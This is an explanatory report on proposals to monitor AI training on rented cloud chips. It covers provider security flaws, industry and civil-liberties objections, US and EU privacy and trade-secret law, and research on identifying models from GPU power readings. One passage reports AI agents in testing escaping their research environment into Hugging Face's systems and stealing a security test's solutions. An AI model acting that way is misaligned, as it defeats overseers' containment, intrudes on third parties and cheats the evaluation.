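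A second provider let several customers share control software more than two years out of date. One of those customers sells the public access to AI models. According to Nanos and colleagues, anyone who used that company's service was exposing personal information to every other customer on the system. The testers demonstrated the attack only between two accounts they owned. At a third provider, a badly configured network let them list 532 machines and other endpoints, including some that belonged to other customers.

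The SemiAnalysis report omits how many of the 25 providers had serious faults and does not name the worst offenders, so readers cannot tell how common such leaks are. The firm also sells research on these companies. But the faults appear to have been real, because in every case the provider confirmed a fix in writing or the testers checked it themselves. Large companies had problems too. Microsoft's Azure, which SemiAnalysis rates highly, ran a version of NVIDIA's driver below the recommended minimum in one of the environments tested.

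Nanos and colleagues also recount a July 2026 break-in that shows how unpredictable intruders have become. AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of the company's research environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to do well on a security test and took the solutions from Hugging Face's database. Hugging Face's staff would not have expected anything they stored to attract intruders. A database of every large customer's training runs would be far more tempting to spies and competitors.

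The largest AI developers already limit what cloud providers can see. They rent bare metal, meaning whole machines without the provider's software on them, require that no system trust another by default, and generally give the provider only read-only access to its own systems. Providers therefore see less of these developers than of other customers, although these developers are the ones regulators most want to monitor.

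### What the industry told the Commerce Department

The most detailed industry objections date from April 2024, when the Commerce Department took comments on its proposed know-your-customer rule for cloud providers. One came from the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (i2Coalition), which represents web hosts, data centers and domain registries, most of them small or medium-sized, in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024). Another came from the US Chamber of Commerce, whose members include global cloud companies and many of their customers, in a letter by Voci (2024), then its vice president for cyber policy. The i2Coalition also joined other associations in a letter asking Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo to reconsider.

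Both complained about cost. The department had estimated that an identity check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The i2Coalition cited a 2022 survey in which banks reported spending 31 to 210 days and $500 to $4,500 on each customer review. It also doubted the department's low estimate that the rule would cover 25 providers, since the Census Bureau counts more than 17,000 companies in the matching category. Because a provider cannot know who is foreign without checking everyone, the coalition warned that people would have to prove their identity to start a blog or store family photos.

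A bank's review of a corporate client is surely more thorough than most cloud accounts would need, so the true cost probably lies between the two estimates. Even a modest cost matters for small accounts, but not for the largest training runs. A $4,500 review would add less than a thousandth of one percent to the roughly $520 million cost of a run of 10²⁶ operations. The cost objection is therefore a good argument for limiting the rule to the few customers who can train frontier models.

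The associations also argued that the checks would not work. Voci pointed out that foreign hackers often use stolen credentials, which make them look like Americans, and abandon rented machines quickly. According to the security company CrowdStrike, intruders in 2023 took an average of 62 minutes to spread beyond the first computer they broke into, and the fastest took two minutes. Both associations cited a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security, which had concluded in 2023 that identity checks were unlikely to reduce this kind of abuse.

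That evidence concerns hackers who need a few cheap machines for a short time. A company training a frontier model needs thousands of chips for months, so the speed of hackers is weak evidence of whether identity checks would catch it. False identities are a more serious problem. Tan notes that shell companies can hide who owns a customer and that foreign developers can spread a large training run over several data centers. Identity checks at one provider could miss both.

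The two associations disagreed about what providers can see. The i2Coalition wrote that providers "do not have the means to monitor customer workloads" and would not know when a customer was training a model. It argued that even if providers could look, they lacked the experts to judge whether a model met the government's definition of a dangerous one. Voci accepted that providers can see the amount of computing, the type of chip and the period of use, but called these "the only criteria into which a provider normally will have visibility". In May 2026 Tan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote that providers generally say they do not monitor workloads, partly to protect customers' privacy, but are technically able to do so.

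These statements are more compatible than they seem. A small web host in 2024 probably had no monitoring of this kind, while the commercial providers that Heim and colleagues interviewed often already did. Rahman and Tajdari have since shown that software can usually separate training from other work using standard readings, which weakens the complaint about missing expertise. But their classifier cannot tell whether a model could help a hacker, which was the question at issue in the 2024 proposal, so the i2Coalition's objection still holds on that point.

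The i2Coalition proposed letting providers rely on customers' certifications. A customer would state whether its model met the government's technical conditions, and a provider that accepted the statement would have met its duty. As precedent, the coalition cited a federal captioning rule that lets television distributors rely on programmers' certifications unless they know, or should know, that a certification is false.

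Under that exception, a provider whose own telemetry showed a huge training run should have known that a customer's denial was false, while a provider that kept no telemetry could honestly say that it did not know. The safe harbor would therefore reward providers for not collecting telemetry. It would also give the government little beyond the developer's own word, which is what Heim and colleagues wanted providers to check. Providers can do some of that checking with billing records, without any telemetry. For example, 5,000 H200 chips rented for three months could perform at most about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so if a customer rented only those chips and certifies that its model took fewer than 10²⁶, the statement must be true of anything it trained there.

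Voci asked the department to require reports only when a foreign customer trained a model with a specific amount of computing, such as 10²⁶ operations, on export-controlled chips within a limited period, such as three months. The provider would report the amount of computing and the type of infrastructure, but not the customer's training methods or security. About 13,000 H200 chips running at full capacity for 90 days could perform 10²⁶ operations, so customers with smaller clusters would not be reported. Neither would a slower run of the same size, or one divided among providers. Voci also argued that a provider could not lawfully hand over customer records without legal process or the customer's consent, an objection that narrower reports would not remove.

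Both associations feared that customers would leave. Voci wrote that foreign providers generally do not verify identities, and that European governments already suspicious of American access to data would use the rule as a reason to favor their own cloud companies. Tan adds that foreign data centers might replace American chips with Chinese ones to avoid the paperwork. He also thinks Chinese companies probably prefer to rent in third countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States.

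The first measure of the commercial effect followed the export rule of November 2026, which BIS (2026) presented as compatible with spreading American technology for legitimate commercial use. On December 5, a news summary on AIAIAI.FYI (*SemiAnalysis*, 2026) reported that the research firm SemiAnalysis had tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers had delayed or canceled since the rule appeared. That is a large sum for two and a half weeks, but it doesn't show how much customers dislike monitoring, because the rule requires licenses to serve many Chinese companies at all. The rule may take longer to affect other customers. Morrison Foerster advises data center operators to consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from those that serve everyone else, which would let a provider limit its closest scrutiny to one group.

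### What trade-secret law protects

American trade-secret law gives customers some protection, but mostly after a leak. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a company can sue in federal court if someone takes or misuses its secrets. Information counts as a trade secret if it has economic value because competitors do not know it and cannot easily discover it by proper means, and if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. Details of a failed training run or a planned launch date would probably have that kind of value, but the size of a cluster would not if newspapers had already reported it.

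Whether a customer has taken reasonable measures depends largely on its contract. A customer that lets the provider share usage data with business partners will struggle to call that data secret, while one whose contract restricts the data to billing and maintenance has a much stronger claim. The measures need not be perfect. In *E. I. duPont de Nemours v. Christopher* (1970), two photographers had taken aerial pictures of an unfinished DuPont chemical plant in Texas, and an expert could have used the pictures to work out a secret process for making methanol. A federal appeals court held that this was an improper way to learn a secret and that DuPont did not have to put a roof over the construction site to protect its process.

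Inferring a customer's plans from power draw is similar, since it also means working out a secret from its outward signs. But the photographers had no business relationship with DuPont, whereas a provider receives its readings lawfully. A customer suing its provider would therefore have to show that the provider broke a duty to keep the information confidential or to use it only for certain purposes, which is another reason to put such limits in the contract.

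The 2016 act does not restrict lawful government activity. It also protects people who confidentially report a suspected violation of law to an official, so a provider's employee who reported a suspicious training run this way would not be liable for revealing the customer's secrets. Once the government has the information, the customer depends on the rules that bind officials.

The main safeguard is a criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 1905, which forbids federal employees from disclosing business secrets they learn in their work unless the law authorizes it. It covers a company's operations and style of work as well as its trade secrets, so it would very likely cover a usage record. An employee who breaks it faces a fine, up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. However, it has gaps. Another law, or a properly adopted regulation, can authorize disclosure. The statute applies to a person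 "being an officer or employee", so it may not cover people who learn a secret in government and reveal it after they leave. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that companies cannot sue under the statute directly, although they can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release their information.

Competitors might also request the records under the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The leading case, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), concerned data much like usage records. A South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store in the country took in from food stamps. The Supreme Court held that such figures are confidential at least when their owner customarily keeps them private and the government has given an assurance of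 privacy. A rule that required usage reports could easily include that assurance. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 separately bars the public release of export license applications unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that release would serve the national interest.

The Constitution comes into play if the government itself gives a secret away. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the chemical company Monsanto challenged a pesticide law that let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publish some of the safety data companies had submitted and use it in reviewing competitors' products. Monsanto had spent more than $23 million producing its data. The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property, which the government may not take without paying for it. Whether there had been a taking depended on what the company could reasonably have expected when it handed over the data:

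- Before October 1972, the pesticide law made no promise of secrecy, so there was no taking. The Court said that the criminal statute on disclosure was not such a promise.
- From October 1972 to September 1978, the law let companies mark data as trade secrets and barred the EPA from disclosing it. Breaking that promise could be a taking.
- After September 1978, the law said openly how the EPA would use and disclose the data. A company that submitted data anyway, in return for permission to sell its product, had no claim.

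The wording of the monitoring rule would therefore matter a great deal for usage records. If the rule promised confidentiality and the government later published a customer's records, the customer would resemble Monsanto in the middle period. If the rule warned from the start that the government might publish them, officials would compare the customer to Monsanto after 1978. That comparison might fail, because renting chips from a private company is not a benefit that the government grants. The Supreme Court distinguished *Monsanto* on this ground in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), where the government had required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop. The Court said that selling produce was not a special government benefit.

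A report kept inside the government under a duty of secrecy would be much harder to challenge as a taking, because the customer would still have its secret. Even a customer with a good claim probably could not stop the disclosure, since the Court in *Monsanto* refused to block the pesticide law and left the company to seek compensation afterward. The customer would then have to prove in court what a few weeks of secrecy about its next model had been worth.

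## What civil-liberties groups object to, and the law on government access

Trade-secret law protects a company's commercial interest in its data. Civil-liberties groups are more concerned with account holders, such as a dissident who rents a server, and with how easily officials could get their records. Much of their writing about cloud monitoring responds to *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security that would have made American providers verify foreign customers and report some large training runs.

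These groups objected to identity checks, record keeping and reports to the government, and said little about hardware. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a digital-rights group in Washington, noted that a provider's reports would include information about the training run, but did not discuss how the provider would detect the run. Neither it nor the Consumer Choice Center, a consumer advocacy group, mentioned hardware telemetry in its comment, although the proposal would have required providers to describe their detection tools. Their arguments apply to GPU readings only by extension, and some apply better than others.

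### Renting a server anonymously

The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) lists uses of rented servers, such as storing private documents and photos, running AI models and operating virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide internet traffic from outsiders. Like the i2Coalition, the group argued that verifying foreigners would mean verifying everybody, so Americans would also lose private access to these services. The i2Coalition also pointed out that the department had named proxy services, which relay a person's traffic, among the products it meant to cover. If that included VPNs, people who wanted to stay anonymous online would have to identify themselves to buy one.

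The Center for Democracy & Technology reasoned that a provider might demand a US passport, a green card or possibly a birth certificate from Americans, because a driver's license, which foreign visitors can also get, would not be enough. The group was especially worried about journalists, dissidents and business people who often travel abroad.

Researchers who favor monitoring, such as Sastry and colleagues, reply that a size threshold would keep nearly all these people out of the system. A provider can apply one by counting chips, without knowing anyone's name. Someone who rents eight H200 chips pays about $1,075 a day at the 2024 price and could stay anonymous. To reach the threshold in the November 2026 export rule, that person would need 95 accounts of the same size and a way to connect them over a fast network. The 2024 proposal, however, used size only to decide which training runs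 a provider reported, and its identity checks applied to small accounts as well. These researchers are therefore defending a much narrower rule than the one the groups opposed.

The International Center for Law & Economics, a research center, defended identity checks themselves in its *Comments on the Advanced Notice Of Proposed Rulemaking*, which answered an earlier request for comments, before the department added AI training to its plans. The center accepted that American constitutional law has long protected anonymous speech, but called anonymity "just one value among many". It argued that providers may check too little if left alone, because other people suffer much of the harm when a hacker uses an anonymous account. It wanted a small set of initial checks, repeated from time to time, with each provider free to choose its own technology. It also urged the government to consider requiring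 online services more broadly to verify their business customers.

Checking only businesses would cover almost every customer able to train a large model and spare most private individuals, but it might not spare activists who work through organizations. The Global Network Initiative warned of harm to civil society organizations and marginalized people around the world in its *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024). Its members include human-rights groups and technology companies, among them Google and Microsoft, so it also speaks for some of the providers that would have had to do the checking.

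*IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argues that identity checks may do little good, since attackers can recruit Americans to open accounts or invent American identities. The proposed regulation already let the Commerce Department exempt a provider that ran an approved program to deter abuse of its service. The institute wanted such programs to be the default, preferably run by a consortium of providers, with identity checks as the fallback. This could preserve customers' anonymity, but a provider that does not know its customers has to judge them by their behavior, which gives it a reason to watch their machines more closely.

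### Records that officials and thieves can reach

The Global Network Initiative also objected that a provider with a large store of customer data will attract government orders and hackers. The Center for Democracy & Technology added that the rule would create targets for some of the attacks it was meant to prevent. In security tests, Nanos and colleagues found that one access key at one provider opened every customer's logs, which makes the fear of theft credible.

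Official demand for stored data can grow quickly, as it did for Google's location records. In 2016 Google received its first geofence warrant, a court order for data on the phones near a crime scene. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a Supreme Court ruling on one such warrant. In July 2025 Google moved users' location records from its own servers to their devices, and says it can no longer answer such warrants. A compute provider that deleted its readings soon after checking them would likewise have little to hand over.

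The same approach could work for identity documents. The Center for Democracy & Technology asked the department to make providers destroy an American's proof of status promptly after checking it, and to keep less data on foreigners for a shorter time. That fits the International Center for Law & Economics' preference for minimal checks. But short retention would protect attackers as well as innocent customers, and the department wanted two years of records so that prosecutors could trace foreign attackers after they had closed their accounts.

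### Reports on lawful work

The Consumer Choice Center objected that the 2024 rule would make providers notify the authorities without a judge's order or any suspicion of a crime, which it considered unconstitutional. Banks report transfers they find suspicious, but the trigger for a report under this rule was training a model that *could* aid malicious cyber activity, which is usually legal.

The Center for Democracy & Technology could not tell what kind of large model would fall outside the rule's trigger. It pointed out that the department's definition of malicious activity included disinformation and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information), which almost any model that writes text or makes images could help with. The department had not yet issued the technical conditions that were supposed to narrow the rule.

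A high threshold addresses much of this complaint about breadth. At 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the 2023 executive order, very few developers would ever be reported. Those few would still be reported for lawful work, and that reporting has to be justified by what their models might do.

The abuse-prevention alternative may make this problem worse. The Consumer Choice Center noted that the exemption's conditions included "voluntary cooperation" with law enforcement, such as giving investigators access to forensic information. It feared that companies would have both a legal path and an incentive to hand over more than the law requires. The Institute for Security and Technology asked the department to give providers a fair chance to fix problems before losing their exemption, but proposed no similar protection for customers whom providers wrongly report.

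### Uses beyond the first purpose

A monitoring system can also expand beyond its original purpose. Under the 2024 proposal, the question was whether a model had dangerous capabilities, which a provider cannot learn from the number of chips and hours. Lu (2025) argues in *Compute Monitoring*, a student article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, that such a rule would push providers to examine customers' training data and other content, and that the government might end up requiring a way around encryption. A rule based on the amount of computing creates much less of this pressure.

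Inflation has quietly widened the reach of the banking rules on which the department modeled its proposal. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, a figure the Treasury set in 1972. By 2023 inflation had cut its value by more than 85%, and banks and other businesses filed about 20.8 million of these reports that year. A threshold measured in computing operations could likewise cover more workloads as computing prices fall. Regulators could use the yearly reviews that Sastry and colleagues recommend to raise the threshold in response, but they could also lower it if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing.

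Officials may also use existing subpoena powers for new purposes. In a February 2026 letter, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) asked technology companies not to give immigration agencies user data in response to certain subpoenas until a court had confirmed that the subpoenas were lawful. One of the laws it named, 19 U.S.C. 1509, allows customs officials to examine records about imports. In 2017 customs officials used it to demand the identity of the person behind a Twitter account critical of the government, and withdrew the demand after Twitter sued. The letter does not concern AI workloads, but officials could use the same tactic to seek a provider's records of customers' names and logins.

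### Right-to-compute laws

Some state legislators want to protect people's access to computing. The Montana Legislature's *Right to compute* (2025) applies to government actions that restrict people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes, where this infringes their rights to property and free expression. Such actions must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. American courts use a similar test for laws that restrict speech because of its content, and few laws survive it. The preamble to the *Right to Compute Act* acknowledges industry leaders' concern that some uses of powerful computing may endanger public health and safety.

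Montana had the only right-to-compute law when ALEC Action, the lobbying arm of a conservative association of state legislators, urged New Hampshire to pass the second in its 2026 session (*Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute*). More states may have passed one since. Ohio and South Dakota were considering similar bills, according to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*. A separate New Hampshire proposal to put the right into the state constitution died in January 2026, according to LegiScan's *NH CACR6* (2025).

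These laws would do little against monitoring. A state ban on large training runs would plainly restrict computing, but a monitored customer can still run whatever it likes, so it would have to persuade a court that surveillance discourages lawful work enough to count as a restriction. A state statute also cannot stop a federal agency from acting under federal law.

### A request for six months of GPU readings

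Suppose a federal agency without a warrant asks a provider for six months of GPU readings for one customer. At nine readings a second from each of 1,000 chips, that is about 140 billion numbers. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. If the request counts as a search, the agency will usually need a warrant, which a judge grants only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime.

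Two Supreme Court cases from the 1970s favor the agency. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that a bank's customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his checks and deposit slips, because he had voluntarily given them to the bank. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a person dials. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. The ACLU of Massachusetts (2026) calls it "frankly absurd in the year 2026", but it remains the law. A customer that chooses to rent chips, knowing that the provider's equipment measures them, seems to be in much the same position as the bank's customer.

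The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained a week of records showing which cell towers a suspect's phone had used. The Court held that this was a search because the records revealed far more about his life than checks or phone numbers would. It also reasoned that he had not really chosen to share them, since people can hardly live without a phone.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie*. Police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia had used a geofence warrant to get Google's Location History, which recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, often to within 20 meters. The government argued that two hours of data revealed too little to matter and that users had opted in to the service. The Court rejected both arguments, saying that the Fourth Amendment applies however little information officials obtain, and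 that people do not give up their privacy by doing "the ordinary things cell-phone users do". It sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to a lower court.

One distinction in the ruling could help cloud customers. The Court observed that phone companies keep cell-tower records for their own business and that most customers never look at them. Location History belongs more to the user, because people consult it as a kind of journal. Many cloud customers likewise check their GPU readings on a dashboard to follow their work, so they could argue that the readings are their own records, which the provider merely stores.

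The agency would probably win on coarse readings from a large company. The records in *Chatrie* showed where a person went, while GPU readings show how hard a company's machines worked. Few people need a cluster of AI chips for ordinary life. Companies also have weaker privacy rights than individuals, and in *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986) the Court found no search when the Environmental Protection Agency photographed a chemical plant from the air. Lu similarly concludes that the third-party doctrine may limit protection for usage figures but not for encrypted content. The privacy law blog TeachPrivacy points out that phones and banks were already indispensable in the 1970s, so the line between the old cases and the new ones is less stable than the Court suggests.

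The closest precedent may be a 2018 federal appeals court ruling on electricity meters in Naperville, Illinois, which recorded each home's power use every 15 minutes. The court held that collecting this data was a search, because the pattern of power use reveals what people do at home. But it found the search reasonable, since the city used the data to run its electricity system and not to prosecute anyone. The court warned that it might decide differently if the city measured more often or gave the police easier access. GPU readings are taken 900 times as often as Naperville's, though the ruling concerned homes, not data centers.

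A customer's legal position against government access improves as the measurements come closer to revealing the content of its workload. Lu argues that encrypting data or using confidential computing is the digital equivalent of locking a briefcase, and some lower courts have treated encrypted files that way. The legal scholar Orin Kerr disagrees, comparing encryption to translating a text, which does not create a right to stop the government from reading it.

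### Making providers keep records, or look for them

The agency can get six months of readings only if the provider has kept them, so a regulator may want to require record-keeping in advance. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made banks keep copies of customers' checks and other records. The Court reasoned that keeping a record was not a seizure, since officials still needed ordinary legal process to see it. It also upheld a requirement to report large cash transactions. But two justices whose votes decided the case warned that extending the reporting requirement significantly would raise serious constitutional questions.

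In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a city ordinance that made hotels keep guest registers and show them to the police on demand. A hotel owner who refused could go to jail. The Court struck down the inspection requirement because hotels had no chance to challenge a demand before a neutral decision-maker, but it did not object to the registers themselves. A rule that made providers keep six months of readings might therefore survive, while a rule that let the agency collect them on the spot would not. The right in *Patel* belonged to the hotels, so a cloud customer would depend on its provider to contest a request and might never hear of it. For similar reasons, the Electronic Frontier Foundation asked technology companies to give users as much notice as possible before complying with immigration subpoenas.

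A duty to create readings is harder to defend than a duty to keep them. The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so a provider is free to measure its machines for its own purposes. Lu explains that a private company can become the government's agent if it searches mainly to help the government, and that appeals courts use different tests for this. The leading cases concern child sexual abuse images. Federal law requires online companies to report the images they find but not to look for them, so several courts have treated the companies' scanning as private. In one case a court accepted Facebook's bare statement that it had an independent business purpose.

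Lu thinks the 2024 proposal fell on the safe side of this line, because it required providers to report only the training they knew about. A rule that ordered providers to classify every large workload would probably fall on the other side, at least for customers whose machines the provider does not monitor now. The government's position would be weaker still if the provider had to install software on machines the customer controls. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court held that police had conducted a search when they attached a tracking device to a suspect's car, because they had physically intruded on his property. Courts could still find compulsory monitoring reasonable, as the appeals court did in Naperville.

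Officials who receive a report from a private company may look at what the company has already seen, but they need a warrant to go further. Appeals courts disagree about whether a software match counts as having seen something. Two have ruled against the government where no employee had checked the flagged material first, and two have ruled for it. If the stricter courts are right, an agency that received a flag from an automatic classifier would need a warrant to look at the underlying data unless the provider's staff had examined it. Providers would then have a legal reason to inspect customers more closely before reporting them.

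The First Amendment, which protects speech, also limits what the agency may ask the provider to do. Lu thinks the government may require routine figures such as the amount of computing and the length of a training run. An order to give an opinion on whether the customer's model is dangerous would be legally more doubtful. Lu argues that an order to write software that breaks the customer's encryption would be compelled speech, because courts have treated computer code as a form of expression.

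### Content and records under the Stored Communications Act

A request that the Constitution permits may still be illegal. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 protects the customers of any company that offers computer storage or processing to the public, which the Center for Democracy & Technology says includes most compute providers. Without legal process, such a company may not give the government its customers' data unless an exception applies, such as consent or an emergency. The process required depends on the data:

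| What the agency wants | What it would probably need |
|---|---|
| Customer's name, address, payment details, length and type of service | A subpoena, which often needs no judge |
| IP addresses with the time of each login | A subpoena or, as the Center for Democracy & Technology suggests, perhaps a court order |
| Six months of GPU readings | A court order |
| Code, training data, model weights, users' prompts | A warrant |

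The act does not mention GPU readings, but they fit its broad category of other records about a customer. Before the government can get such records, a judge must find specific facts showing that they are relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation. In the example, prosecutors with evidence of illegal exports could probably get the readings, but an agency that only wanted to check whether the customer was following the rules could not. The agency could subpoena records showing which chips the customer rented and for how long, enough to calculate the most computation the customer could have performed.

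The Center for Democracy & Technology concluded that the 2024 reporting duty would have forced providers to break this law. The rule rested partly on general emergency powers over international commerce, which the group argued could not override a specific statute on customer records. The Global Network Initiative raised the same conflict. Congress could remove it by passing a new law. A provider might also write consent into its contracts, though Lu thinks this would count only if the terms were specific and clear.

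The act's protection has gaps. It covers services offered to the public, so it may not cover a company that builds a data center for a single AI developer, as happens for some of the largest training runs. The act also lets a provider give records, though not content, to private companies, and an agency may be able to buy the records from those companies. The privacy group EPIC wants Congress to close this "data broker loophole".

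### Orders to assist intelligence agencies

The government may have another way to get a foreign customer's data. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. A special court approved the general procedures for up to a year at a time, and the government then ordered communications companies to help.

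In 2022 that court ruled that one company was not the kind of service provider the law covered. *The New York Times* later reported that the company ran a data center for cloud computing. In April 2024 Congress widened the definition to include almost any service provider with access to equipment that transmits or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as hotels and restaurants. CyberScoop reported that critics argued the new definition could dramatically expand surveillance, and EPIC wants Congress to revise it. A company that rents out AI chips would easily meet the new definition.

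Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but surveillance under it has not stopped. *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that existing orders remain in force until they expire, and that the government can still ask the special court to compel a company that refuses to comply. Collection can continue until March 17, 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). In November, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported that supporters hoped to attach a renewal to the annual defense bill before the new Congress takes office. One pending Senate bill would narrow the definition of a provider and require a warrant to search the collected data for information about Americans, while a House bill would renew the old law unchanged. If Congress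 does nothing, the agencies will generally need an individual order for each target.

Section 702 did not allow the government to target an American customer. The government could target a foreign customer abroad if it expected to gain foreign intelligence. It would then be more likely to want the customer's communications than its GPU readings, and the customer would probably never find out.

### The same request in the European Union

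European law treats a request about one customer differently from a duty to watch everyone. Article 8 of the Digital Services Act, a 2022 regulation on online services, forbids governments to place hosting and similar companies under a general obligation to monitor the information they store or transmit, or to actively look for signs of illegal activity. Cloud providers count as hosting companies. A request for six months of readings from one customer is specific, so Article 8 would not block it. A law that made providers classify every customer's workload to find illegal training would be much more vulnerable to challenge. Its defenders could argue that power draw is not information the customer stores, but the ban on general duties to look for illegal activity would apply either way. A duty limited to a few very large customers would be easier to defend.

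The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies only to personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable human being. Readings from a company's training cluster usually describe machines and a company, which the GDPR does not protect. They can still become personal data, because a provider's logs may connect them to the engineer who started a job or logged in at night to restart it. If the customer is a freelancer renting one GPU, the readings may show when she works.

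Whether data is personal can also depend on who holds it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that a changing IP address was personal data for a website operator that had legal means of identifying the user. In 2025 it held that data with the names removed may be personal for the organization that can restore them, but not for a recipient that has no reasonable way to do so. A provider could therefore remove the account names from the six months of readings, which might then be personal data for the provider but not for the agency. That would not work if the agency already knew which customer it had asked about and that customer was one person.

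Where the GDPR applies, the provider needs a legal basis for keeping the readings, must limit their use to specified purposes and must delete them when it no longer needs them. A proportionate monitoring law could supply the legal basis. The Center for Democracy & Technology argued that the two-year retention period in the 2024 American proposal conflicted with the GDPR, and the International Center for Law & Economics wanted providers to have enough flexibility to comply with both the proposal and the GDPR.

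Since August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has allowed authorities in one member state to order data for criminal cases directly from a provider in another. GPU readings would probably count as "traffic data", which includes technical records a service generates about its use. An order for traffic data generally requires a judge's approval and a suspected crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years. A regulator could not use such an order only to check whether a customer had crossed a computing threshold.

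## How much hardware measurements reveal about a model and its users

How well the law protects a customer's GPU readings depends partly on what the readings reveal. Rahman and Tajdari call the nine readings behind their training classifier "privacy-preserving". Security researchers trying to extract secrets from such readings have identified a model's design from power and temperature alone, though only for small models whose readings they had already recorded. Finer measurements can also reveal much of what a model's users write.

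### Why a model's design affects power and heat

Most language models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers, one after another. Each layer contains several attention heads, which compute how strongly each token bears on the others. Designers choose the number of layers, the number of heads and the width (how many numbers represent each token), which together make up the model's architecture. Two companies' models can share an architecture and still differ, because training gives them different weights.

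A larger model does more arithmetic and moves more data for every token. Chips use electricity when their transistors switch, so a larger model makes the chip draw more power or draw it for longer, and almost all of that electricity becomes heat. The chip works through the layers in order, and different kinds of layer use its arithmetic units and memory differently, so its power draw rises and falls in a pattern that follows the architecture. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2022), Maia, Xiao and colleagues held a $3 magnetic sensor to a GPU's power cable and recovered the number, type, width and order of a network's layers from a single query.

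Engineers who plan the electricity supply of data centers also rely on the link between workload and power use. According to *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a collection of GPU power recordings, the energy used in each step of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) closely follows the number of operations in that step. During inference, power depends on the size of the model, the number of requests it handles at once and the length of the text. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) reports that GPUs switch between reading prompts at high power, writing answers at lower power, and idling.

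Inferring a model from its power draw is harder than predicting power draw from a known model, because different workloads can draw the same amount of power. A small model with many users may draw as much as a large one with few. Researchers deal with this by recording the power draw of models they know and training a classifier to recognize similar patterns in new measurements.

### Naming a model from its power and temperature

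Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) ran the most directly relevant test of hardware counters in *Energon*. They assumed that two customers share a GPU and that one of them, without administrator rights, tries to identify the other's model using only the chip's power draw and temperature. These readings come from the same NVIDIA query tools that supply Rahman and Tajdari's classifier.

The researchers first built small transformer models for translation and measured their power draw as they ran. It rose in steps because the model had a longer text to process each time it added a word, and models with more layers produced more steps. An older type of image-recognition network drew a nearly constant 27.5 watts, so transformers were easier to recognize.

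For the main experiment they used an NVIDIA A40, a data-center GPU. They ran each model for 120 seconds at a time and measured power and temperature about seven times a second, which gives about 840 readings of each per recording. They made 100 recordings of each model, trained a small neural network on 80% of them and tested it on the rest.

| Models | What the classifier had to find | Average accuracy |
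|---|---|---|
| Nine language models the researchers built | Number of attention heads | 100% |
| The same nine | Number of layers, once it knew the heads | 96–100% |
| Eight public language models | Which of four families the model belonged to | 89% |
| Eight public vision models | Which of four families the model belonged to | 85% |
| Public models within selected families | Number of heads or layers | 100% |

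The 89% is less impressive than it looks because four of the eight language models came from Google's T5 family, so someone who always answered "T5" would have been right half the time. The perfect scores came on tasks with few candidates. To find the number of layers in Meta's translation models, for example, the classifier had to choose between two models, one twice as deep as the other.

When the researchers ran a second job on the same chip, the classifier still identified the language-model family about 89% of the time, and accuracy fell only slightly with three or four jobs. A provider therefore could not assume that sharing a GPU hides what each customer is doing.

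Chaudhuri and colleagues also tested how useful a stolen architecture is. They built a substitute for a public translation model using only its number of layers and heads, and the substitute's translations closely resembled the original's. They then used substitutes for two image classifiers to alter pictures, and about 93% of the altered pictures fooled the real classifiers. Knowing a rival's architecture saves some experiments, but the substitutes still needed training, which accounts for most of the cost of a large model.

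The experiment has three limits that matter for monitoring. All the public models were already in the classifier's library, but a developer's unreleased model would not be. The largest had about three billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of a leading model. The experiment also covered only inference, while most monitoring proposals aim to detect training. The results apply best to a company that runs a downloadable model and wants to keep its choice private, because an observer can record that model in advance.

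A provider would have some advantages over the customer in the experiment. It knows the type of chip, can collect all nine readings from every chip a customer rents, and can keep collecting for months. But the monitoring method that Rahman and Tajdari propose takes one reading a second, and Chaudhuri and colleagues did not test a rate that slow.

### NVIDIA's reply

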